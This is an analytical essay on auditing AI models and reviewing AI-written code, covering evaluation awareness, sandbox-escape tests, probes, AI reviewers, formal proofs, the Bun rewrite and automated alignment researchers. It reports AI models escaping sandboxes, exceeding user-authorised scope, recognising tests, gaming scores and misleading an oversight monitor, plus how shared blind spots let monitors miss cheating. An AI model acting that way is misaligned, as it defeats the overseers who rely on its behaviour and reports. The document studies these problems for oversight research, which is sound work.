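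But these warnings did not lead Anthropic to raise its overall rating. Its announcement of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to Opus 4.8's, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 found no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic later said it had changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after the incident disclosures. This is good evidence that the earlier rating was too confident by the company's own standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the current rating of "low" but thinks these ratings ultimately depend on general impressions of a lot of data.

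A behavioural audit in a simulated environment can reveal a model's willingness to break out, but it can't detect a misconfiguration that leaves real systems within the model's reach in a separate evaluation. The people responsible for that evaluation would have to check for it.

OpenAI's assessments are harder to compare with the attack on Hugging Face. A brief public card doesn't include everything the company tested internally, so OpenAI's tests may have found the problem even though the company published no warning.

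*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) tested whether an automated audit could have produced the same behaviour. The researchers divided the incident into four steps and gave a Petri-based auditor a general description of the behaviour in each, with little or no information about the actual environment. The auditor elicited all four behaviours from GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Some took far more attempts than others, so an auditor with a small computing budget could have missed the harder ones.

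This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an audit would have predicted the attack. The researchers knew which behaviours to look for because the attack had already happened, and they tested a different company's model. They also elicited the steps separately, whereas the real attack involved many agents working together.

### After the incidents

In at least one case, internal tests did affect a release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October 2026, after tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. This was about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI had strong reason to look for that fault. The case is still clear evidence that testing can find a serious problem before a model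 reaches the public, and that a developer will sometimes act on it.

Anthropic also changed its tests for Opus 5.5, adding longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best score of any model so far on the company's automated audit, and the model's *System Card* (2026) keeps the risk rating at "low".

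By November, Anthropic had results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. A model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The 39% figure is consistent with the low level of misaligned behaviour that Anthropic had reported for Mythos 5 in June, because these scenarios were built to tempt a model to escape. It shows how an average over thousands of varied situations can hide a strong tendency in one kind of situation.

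The improvement might be partly an effect of evaluation awareness, since the newest model also recognises tests most often. Three models have published figures for both:

| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test affected a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, sandbox escapes fell by more than 80% while awareness of being tested hardly changed, which suggests that most of the improvement has a cause other than awareness. But the awareness scores come from the general audit, and the models may have recognised the sandbox scenarios as tests more or less often than the audit's scenarios. A better check would be to compare the two models' escape rates while suppressing their internal representation of being tested.

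At the start of September, between the July disclosures and these results, Evan Hubinger warned that auditing is getting very hard. In the same statement, quoted by Axios, he wrote that auditors will need new techniques to keep up, such as interpretability-based ones. His warning carries some weight because he works at Anthropic, which has an interest in its audits looking effective. Opus 5.5's record score three weeks later doesn't refute him, since better behaviour and better recognition of tests can both raise a score.

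White-box tools rarely helped AuditBench's agent find planted faults, which gives some reason to doubt that interpretability will solve the problem soon. These tools may be more useful for deciding which audit results to trust. For example, an auditor could exclude transcripts in which awareness of a test affected the model's choices and calculate the misbehaviour rate from the rest. For Mythos 5.2, that would leave 57% of the transcripts, probably with too few from high-stakes scenarios.

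## Do these tools explain the code a model writes?

A model that does well in audits can still write code that nobody on the team understands. Explaining how the model works would not solve this, because knowing how the model came to write the code is different from knowing what the code does.

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to write a program that adds up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The model wrote a loop that starts at position 1 and moves two places at a time, so the program looks only at odd positions. Researchers with a perfect account of the computation that made the model write "1" would know where the mistake came from, but they would still have to understand the loop and the task to recognise it as a mistake.

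In a large program, even more depends on things outside the model. Whether the engineer's new data loader skips a record depends on its code, the rest of the training system and the data. The loader would behave the same way if a person had typed the same 2,000 lines. Even with a perfect explanation of how the model produced all 20,000 tokens, the engineer would still have to work out what the program does.

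A model arguably needs some representation of a program in order to write it, and *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents maintain one, covering both their past changes and the edits they are about to make. If people could read this representation, they might learn what design the agent was working towards, which would help explain why it wrote the code this way. But many bugs occur where code differs from what its author intended, and in those cases the representation might describe a program that works even though the code doesn't.

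### Warnings from inside the model

Activations may be more useful for predicting errors than for explaining code. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming problems to a Qwen3 model with four billion weights. A probe used the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model had written any code, to predict whether the code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88 (chance is 0.5). Predictions from prompt length alone scored 0.66, and the probe still scored 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length.

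The probe can't have detected a bug, because the model hadn't written any code yet. It may largely measure how hard the problem is for the model, which Di Cicco did not control for. A team could still use the probe to decide which changes people should read most closely.

In a master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) also tried to locate the faulty lines. The best probe for whole programs had an AUROC of 0.90. For programs that had already failed their tests, the fault was among the three most suspicious lines 81% of the time in the best setting. Judging individual lines was much harder when the set also included correct programs, and the probes were less reliable on real-world software projects. The method therefore seems better suited to debugging a known failure than to approving a change.

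Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well such signals carry over to other data. In four models with seven or eight billion weights, they used a direction in the activations to pick the one correct program out of four. On a set of 1,140 Python tasks, the best set-up was right 71–77% of the time. When they derived the direction from a different set of tasks, written by a language model, the same set-up was right only 16–28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They also tried pairs of programs that differed only in the fault, to get a cleaner signal, but this did not help. Part of the signal seems to be specific to the programs used to find it.

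Results for sparse autoencoders are weaker. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) used short Python problems to look for features linked to correct and incorrect code in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights. Their best error feature had an F1 score of 0.82, a measure that combines the share of faulty programs flagged with the share of flags that are right. But the percentages they report imply that about 70% of the programs were faulty, so flagging every program would have scored about the same. The feature's AUROC was only about 0.6. Steering the model towards correct code fixed 4% of the faulty programs and broke 15% of the correct ones.

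Other researchers have looked for security flaws. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that responds differently to secure and insecure parts of a program. But the most widely used coding agents have private weights, so customers can't read their activations. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, avoided this problem by having five open models, with 7 to 33 billion weights, read code that others had written.

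Wiryadi tested the probes on 147 Python functions that had real vulnerabilities and on the fixed versions. The probes gave the vulnerable version a higher risk score in 61–67% of pairs, where chance is 50%. When asked for a written verdict, the models gave the same answer for both versions in 72–97% of cases. The probes had a smaller advantage, often not statistically significant, over the probability the models assigned to "yes" after some written reasoning.

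The activations in this approach come from a model that reads the code, not from the agent that wrote it, so they explain nothing about that agent. The approach is closer to code review and would work equally well on code written by a person.

Most of these experiments used single functions or short programs, and models much smaller than those that write production code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) extends the probes to models with 30 to 70 billion weights, but trains a separate probe for each combination of model, programming language and type of weakness.

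### AI reviewers

AI reviewers examine the code directly. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. Its engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third would be an improvement. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the figure doesn't show how many false warnings its engineers would have had to read.

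*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside Anthropic, although most of its authors work at Microsoft, which also sells AI coding tools. They collected bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects, then asked AI agents to review the original changes that contained the bugs, without telling them a bug was there. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9% of 1,000 cases. Five months earlier, the figure for Opus 4.6 was 47.7%.

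Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had noticed during review and 64.2% of those that people found only after the change had been merged. The second figure is especially encouraging because human reviewers had missed those bugs.

Results would probably be worse on the engineer's 2,000 lines. The median change in the open-source tasks was 189 lines, and the agents did worse on larger and more varied changes, as well as on bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of the code. On 800 further tasks from one company's private code, performance was up to 25.5% lower, partly because recognising the bugs more often required knowledge of the project. Yang and colleagues also found cases in which agents trusted a misleading description or comment. This is a particular concern with AI-written changes, because the agent that wrote the code often wrote its description and comments too.

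*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower detection rates. The best systems found about a third of 174 known defects in Python projects. The systems used older models, the newest being GPT-5.2, so the result probably understates what current reviewers can do. The detection rate also counts only one known defect per change, so it gives a reviewer no credit for finding a different one.

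Pereira and colleagues tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial AI code reviewer from Google. AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged the tool by whether its comments seemed sensible would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches. The researchers conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than decide what gets merged.

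False alarms are harder to measure, because a comment that doesn't match the known bug may describe another real one. *CR-Bench* (2026), the earlier version of this benchmark, describes a trade-off in which agents either miss serious problems or produce many comments that aren't worth acting on.

Yang and colleagues cite two studies of how AI code review affects developers. In a controlled experiment, expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. In a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, developers acted on many AI comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close. Newer models may do better on both counts, but an AI reviewer that finds more bugs can still distract developers from the most important one.

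A good AI review also doesn't show that the person who approves the change understands it. Spinellis's *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) argues that people who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or they won't get far. Someone approving an AI-written change that has passed its tests doesn't have to understand it, and may accept it while wrongly believing they do.

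### Help with reading the code

Some tools are meant to make the code easier to understand. A summary describes a change in plain language, a dependency graph shows which parts of a program use which others, and a provenance record shows which request, model and session produced each part.

Summaries are the quickest to read, but a language model usually writes them and may leave out an important line. They may also make people overconfident. Spinellis describes the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a mechanism much better than they do. The original study tested students' explanations of devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers, but a fluent summary of the data loader could have the same effect on the engineer, who might not realize how little they understand until a colleague asks how the shuffling works.

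Ordinary software can compute a dependency graph from the code, without relying on a model's description. For the data loader, the graph could show which components call it, and so where a fault might spread. It wouldn't show why the loader shuffles records the way it does, and it could miss connections that the program makes only while running.

Oertel and colleagues mention a small trial by Chou and colleagues, in which 16 developers used a graph-based interface to explore projects that agents had written. The interface shifted their understanding towards the relationships between components. This is promising for large systems, where those relationships are hard to see from individual files, but it doesn't necessarily mean the developers understood more overall.

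A provenance record could preserve the designs that the agent tried and rejected, which would help most in explaining why it chose the final one. There is little experimental evidence on whether such records, or summaries, improve people's understanding of AI-written code.

Some teams prefer to focus on describing what the software should do. The practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* increasingly test specifications and track their versions, as they do with code. The study also describes an emerging idea called regenerative software, in which a team keeps the specifications, tests and infrastructure, and has agents rebuild the program when needed. People would then mainly need to understand the specification, so it would be important to get it right.

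### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. A proof can cover all inputs, while tests check only some. In a language such as Lean, a person or a model writes the proof and a small program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the author. The guarantee still depends on the checker, the specification, and assumptions about the hardware and other software.

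The data loader shows how a specification can be wrong. If the engineer first requires that the output contain every record exactly once, a loader that never shuffles would meet this specification, and a proof that it does would be valid.

She could add that every record must be equally likely to appear in every position. Now imagine a loader that picks a random starting point in the list and goes round from there. With three records, A, B and C, it produces three possible orders:

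ABC, BCA, CAB

Each record is equally likely to come first, second or third, so this loader meets the new specification too. But in a long list, nearly all records would keep their neighbours. If neighbouring records are similar, for example because they come from the same document, this could harm training.

What she probably wants is for every possible order to be equally likely. For *n* different records, this means

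P(any particular order) = 1/n!

where n! is the number of possible orders. With three records there are six, so each should have a probability of 1/6. For a dataset too large to fit in memory, full shuffling may be impractical, and she would have to decide how much is enough. The checker would accept a valid proof for any of these specifications. Only someone who understands what the loader is for can say which one to prove.

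An agent could write the specification as well as the code and the proof, but someone would still have to check that the specification describes what the team needs. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* reports a similar problem with tests, which can become the standard for judging an agent's work simply because they exist. But a specification can be much shorter than the program, so a person may have time to read it properly.

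Proofs used to take too much work for nearly all software. Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that verifying the kernel, or core, of an operating system took about 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, the engineer's 2,000 lines would take between four and five person-years.

AI has clearly made it easier to produce proofs, at least in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It's less clear how much easier AI has made it to verify ordinary software. Mathematicians can often build on definitions that already exist in Lean, but to verify a data loader, someone may first have to formally describe the file system, the random-number generator and several libraries.

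The manuscripts also show that people can know a proof is correct without understanding it. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, even if no mathematician has read the proof. People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript. They may also not know why the theorem is true, or whether the same method would work on another problem. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so people have to check those by reading them carefully.

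Mathematicians can spend years studying a proved theorem, and it will still be true when they finish. People have less time to study software, because it keeps changing. If the team later wants the loader to sample some documents more often than others, they will need a new specification and a new proof. The old proof may not help them much in deciding what the new specification should require.

### What each tool offers the engineer

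For the 2,000-line change, the tools would help with different questions:

| Tool | Question it helps to answer | What the engineer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | Which parts are most likely to be wrong? | Confirm whether there is a fault |
| AI reviewer | Does the change contain bugs? | Check the warnings and allow for missed bugs |
| Dependency graph | What else could the change affect? | Work out how it would affect it |
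| Provenance record | Why did the agent choose this design? | Judge whether the stated reasons are true and sufficient |
| Formal proof | Does the code always meet the specification? | Decide whether the specification is right |

The table doesn't cover whether the agent acted in good faith. An AI reviewer might notice a deliberate weakness, or a test that an overeager agent had disabled. Unlike an audit or a probe, a proof can rule out any sabotage that would violate the specification, whatever the agent's aims. But if the specification covers only the order of the records, a loader that meets it could still copy the records to an outside server.

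If the engineer has only an afternoon, her best option is probably to run an AI reviewer, use a dependency graph to see what the loader affects, and then read the shuffling code herself. She could also ask the agent to split the change into smaller pull requests. AI reviewers do better on smaller changes, and she would be more likely to understand each one before merging it.

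## Can interpreting and auditing grow as fast as AI-written code?

Suppose a team merges eight times as much code as it used to, as Anthropic's engineers do by the company's own count, and spends the same number of hours on review. If people read as carefully as before, they can read one change in eight, and an automated reviewer has to settle the other seven without a person. If the amount of code grows by a factor *g* and human review time by a factor *r*, the share left to machines is

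machine share = 1 − r/g

Doubling the review time would only lower this share from 87.5% to 75%.

People can use an automated reviewer to choose which eighth of the changes they read. Say 16 of 800 changes have a serious fault and people can read 100. A random hundred would contain two of the faulty changes on average. If the reviewer ranked the changes by risk and put 12 of the faulty ones in the top hundred, people would have a chance to catch those 12, but the other four would go in unread. Good ranking can make up for a lot of missing reading time, but it can't help with faults in changes that the reviewer ranks as low risk.

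The figures for how fast people can read code are old but usable. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes 2,500 reviews, ending in May 2006, of 3.2 million lines of code at Cisco Systems. Reviewers who went faster than 400–500 lines an hour found fewer defects per line. The article recommends staying below 300–500 lines an hour and stopping after 60–90 minutes. The company that sold the review tool analysed the data, but an independent study, Kemerer and Paulk's *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), recommends an even slower pace of at most 200 lines an hour. Even at 300, the engineer with the 2,000-line pull request would need nearly seven hours, which is more than her afternoon.

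### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once under Sumner's supervision, and he merged the result after 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a developer's own account.

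| Code to read | At 300 lines an hour | At 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's pull request (2,000 lines) | 6.7 hours | 10 hours |
| Bun's Zig source (535,496 lines) | 1,785 hours | 2,677 hours |
| Lines added by the port (1,009,272) | 3,364 hours | 5,046 hours |

Reading the Zig source alone would take one person about a year of full-time work, or 595 working days at two 90-minute sessions a day. Formal inspection, where several people prepare separately and then meet to go through the code, is slower still. *Inspection rate*, a 1997 University of Washington course slide, estimates that inspecting a million lines takes about 40 person-years, and the port added roughly that many lines. At its peak, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, which would take one person over four hours to read.

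Reading would also have cost more than writing. Sumner values the computing at about $165,000, while paying someone $150 an hour to read the Zig source once would have cost about $268,000.

Sumner read a lot of the code, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side, but he relied mainly on a process in which one Claude translated each file, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning. When Sumner noticed a recurring problem, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. For example, when agents started writing long comments to justify their workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first full translation took about two days.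 The agents spent most of the remaining time getting the code to compile and pass its tests.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. This is a very good result for a million lines, although the 19 include only bugs that someone had noticed. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

Sumner argues that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust code, because the translation follows the original so closely. This is plausible, and it would mean the team kept most of what Naur called its theory of the program. But most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Zig always ran a line whose Rust equivalent was removed from the released version, so part of a tool for web developers stopped working in some cases. An engineer who trusted her knowledge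 of the Zig code could easily have missed this.

Bun was also unusually well suited to this approach. The agents had a working program to copy and a test suite with about a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. Most new software has neither, so a team would have to build much of that testing first or review more of the code.

### Automating interpretability

Explaining a large model by hand would take people even longer. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. At one minute per label, labelling them all would take 500,000 hours.

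Researchers therefore hand most of the labelling to language models. In the standard procedure described by Barez and colleagues, an explainer model reads passages on which a feature is strongly active and proposes a label, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". A second model, the simulator, receives only the label and predicts how active the feature will be on new passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. If the score is low, the explainer tries again.

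Imagine testing that label on four passages, taken from a novel, a Python program that does arithmetic, one that opens a file and one that saves a file:

| | Novel | Arithmetic | Opens a file | Saves a file | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | |
| Prediction from "Python code that reads or writes files" | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.97 |
| Prediction from "Python code" | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.55 |

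The score correctly favours the more specific label, but it measures only how well a label predicts when the feature is active. A label with a high score may therefore leave out what the model does with the feature. How accurate labels seem also depends heavily on how strict the test is, as with the neuron descriptions discussed earlier.

Researchers have automated parts of circuit discovery. Software can find the components that matter for a model's response to a prompt, and newer systems also generate hypotheses about what a circuit does. Barez and colleagues rate the scalability of automated interpretability as medium and its robustness to deception by a model as low.

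AI agents can also run whole experiments. In April 2026, Anthropic published results from a project testing whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while a group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

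Auditing agents are easy to run in parallel because each conversation with the target model is separate. Reading activations is also partly automated now, as in Anthropic's checks for evaluation awareness.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, that try to fix faults in open models with roughly two to seven billion weights. The three did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

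For each of ten kinds of failure, helper agents first surveyed the published methods. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method, described it in a short paper and submitted the code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again.

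The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If an agent closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the geometric mean would be about 43%. It would be zero if the score on any benchmark didn't improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

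For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven:

| Failure | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Hours until the agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0 (every human idea scored zero) |
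| Deception | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) | 26% | 7.4 |

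The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of training, while one researcher's eight hours would cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so some of their advantage is luck. In another test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. This suggests that the agents needed little human direction on these tasks, at least once people had defined the failure and chosen how to measure it.

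For all ten failures, the top method improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, as well as on those they had optimised for. The gains carried over when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and Petri audits found less of the targeted behaviour in almost every comparison.

They also tried a harder case, closer to what a developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, its best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This doesn't show that the two versions were about equally safe overall, because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

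The researchers acknowledge that their results apply only to failures people already know how to measure. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and the methods might have harmed abilities outside the three areas they checked. They also warn that the strongest researchers at leading developers might have produced better ideas.

Agents can fix a failure without explaining its cause. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This reduced the behaviour, but it doesn't show what computation made the model sycophantic, or whether that computation is gone or just inactive in the tests. The agents' short papers help people understand each training method, but they don't describe what changed inside the model.

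Understanding can help with the fix, though. Many of the methods for jailbreaks included editing a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request, and researchers had found that direction through interpretability. A team may still reasonably accept a fix it can't explain if the alternative is leaving the failure in place, but it would then have to rely on repeated tests to learn whether the failure had returned.

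### Why auditing might keep up

A behavioural audit mostly examines a model, and one model may write thousands of changes, so eight times as much code doesn't have to mean eight times as many audits. If people spent 100 hours auditing a model that went on to write 10,000 changes, they would have spent 36 seconds per change. Anthropic released roughly one model a month during 2026, which means a lot of audits, but new code arrives far more often than new models.

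The auditors also improve along with the models they are based on, as Yang and colleagues found for AI code reviewers. Soon after training a better model, a developer can use it to audit the next one. Developers can run more auditing agents whenever they have the computing power, whereas training a human reviewer takes years.

Machines can sometimes reduce an enormous amount of checking to something people can read. After the port, Bun's team began running its parsers, the parts that interpret input files, on automatically generated inputs around the clock. By July, the parsers had run 100 billion times. Claude proposed fixes for the bugs this testing found, which led to about 15 pull requests that people reviewed.

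I think this is the most realistic way for a small team to keep up. It works well for crashes, which a computer can recognise without judgement, but an agent that quietly weakens a safety check gives no such clear signal.

### Why it might fall behind

A dictionary of features describes only one model, so researchers have to train and label a new dictionary for each new model. The computing power this takes can grow much faster than the model's size. Behavioural audits carry over more easily, but Chen and colleagues note that people have to adapt their benchmarks to each model, because tasks become too easy as models improve.

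AI auditors may also share blind spots with the models they examine. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses a share *m* of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a fault is

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 9% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 19.5%, and with a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing. In Bun's case, the translator and both reviewers were copies of Claude. Giving the reviewers a separate context kept the translator's reasoning from influencing them, but it couldn't remove weaknesses all three shared through training.

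The same problem limits the evidence on cheating by the automated alignment researchers. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. In the others, agents imitated a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor about a banned plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the model that confirmed each case were all Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% would leave out any form of cheating that Opus 4.8 tends to overlook. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

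Developers can reduce shared blind spots by using models from different companies as auditors, as Anthropic did with the judges in Petri 2.0, though these models may still have been trained on much of the same text. Tests, compilers and formal proofs are more independent, although a model may have written the tests or the specification. A developer could measure how much two auditors' blind spots overlap by planting faults and counting how often both miss the same ones.

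In interpretability, a single explainer model can repeat the same mistake across every feature it labels. Barez and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which developers use automated interpretability to improve a model and then use that model for further interpretability work. The model's scores might keep rising without its explanations becoming more accurate.

Human reading time is another limit. At five minutes each, the 2,100 transcripts from the saboteur test would take 175 hours to read, and Bowman had two hours. At ten minutes each, the 1,601 short papers would take about 267 hours. People need summaries, but AI-written summaries can leave out evidence, as happened in the saboteur test.

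Safety work also competes with capability research for computing power. Developers very likely give much more of it to capabilities, because they sell more capable models, but the split is mostly private. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how they divide their computing power, and suggest that governments collect the figures confidentially. They also argue that safety work may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues share this concern. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour, but some serious failures may appear only after days of autonomous work. Agents studying such failures would get far fewer attempts in the same time.

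### Guardrails for automated interpretability

Barez and colleagues propose five layers of safeguards:

| Guardrail | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Human sampling | Experts check a random share of the explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones the automatic checks flagged |
| Consistency and causal checks | The pipeline explains the same feature several times with different settings or explainer models, and tests some explanations by changing the target's activations |
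| Adversarial tests | Auditors build features designed to fool the pipeline and see whether it is fooled |
| Error estimates | Auditors test the pipeline on mechanisms that people have already explained, and the pipeline reports its confidence and likely error rate |
| Rules for regulators | Regulators treat automated explanations as hypotheses until a person or a causal test has confirmed them, and repeat the analysis when the target model changes |

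They propose that people decide what counts as a valid explanation or a worrying finding, and that machines do most of the searching. These proposals are sensible. Comparing several explainer models could reveal mistakes that only one of them makes, but it would be less useful for mistakes they all make, which is why the causal tests matter.

Human sampling runs into the same arithmetic as code review. Checking 5% of 30 million labels would mean checking 1.5 million, which would take 25,000 hours at one minute each. If auditors only want to know how often labels are wrong, they need far fewer. With *e* as the expected error rate and *w* as the margin of error, the sample they need for 95% confidence is about

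n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / w²

Estimating an error rate of around 10% to within two percentage points takes 864 labels, or about 14 hours of work, however large the dictionary is.

A sample this small would almost certainly miss rare but serious mistakes. If one label in 100,000 described a dangerous feature as harmless, the dictionary would contain 300 such labels. A 5% sample would include about 15 of them, while a sample of 864 would have less than a 1% chance of including any. Barez and colleagues also suggest that people concentrate on features whose labels sound relevant to safety, but this would miss the 300 mislabeled features because their labels sound harmless.

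## Must a person understand, or is it enough that a machine checks?

When a team has time to read only a fraction of its code, it has to decide whether anyone needs to understand the rest. Some developers are content to set the goals and let machines check the results. Others argue that approving something without understanding it isn't really oversight.

### Steering by intent

In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described the hands-off way of working in a document titled "Steps of AI Adoption". Bodkin and colleagues report that he placed Anthropic on step 3 and "pushing toward 4". On step 3, automatic reviews and controls on what the agents receive serve as safeguards, and people manage by exception, stepping in only when something seems wrong. On step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and "you steer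 by intent and monitor by exception". Neither step includes a check that anyone understands the code, though a guide to adopting AI needn't cover every control a company uses.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Simon Willison describes a team that already works without looking at its code. The team tests its software against simulated copies of outside services, such as part of the messaging service Slack. Engineers may have wanted such copies for years, but building them cost too much before agents could do it. So a team that stops reading its code can put some of the savings into much better tests.

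Lu and colleagues (2026) would go further. In *Nature*, they describe an agenda for automating AI research from end to end without human inspection. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lu's team acknowledges that making this safe is an open problem.

People who rely on machine checks don't necessarily trust the agents that write the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI can't assume its code-generating systems are trustworthy or correct, and offer automated review as one of several checks. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviewed every internal pull request at OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. The same Codex model wrote and reviewed the code, so its reviews probably shared some of the blind spots in its code. Positive reactions also don't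 show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

The best argument for letting machines do the checking and having people review only the exceptions is that human reading was never very reliable. AI reviewers now catch many bugs that people overlooked, and they don't get tired after 90 minutes as people do. But this approach works well only if exceptions are rare and somebody notices them.

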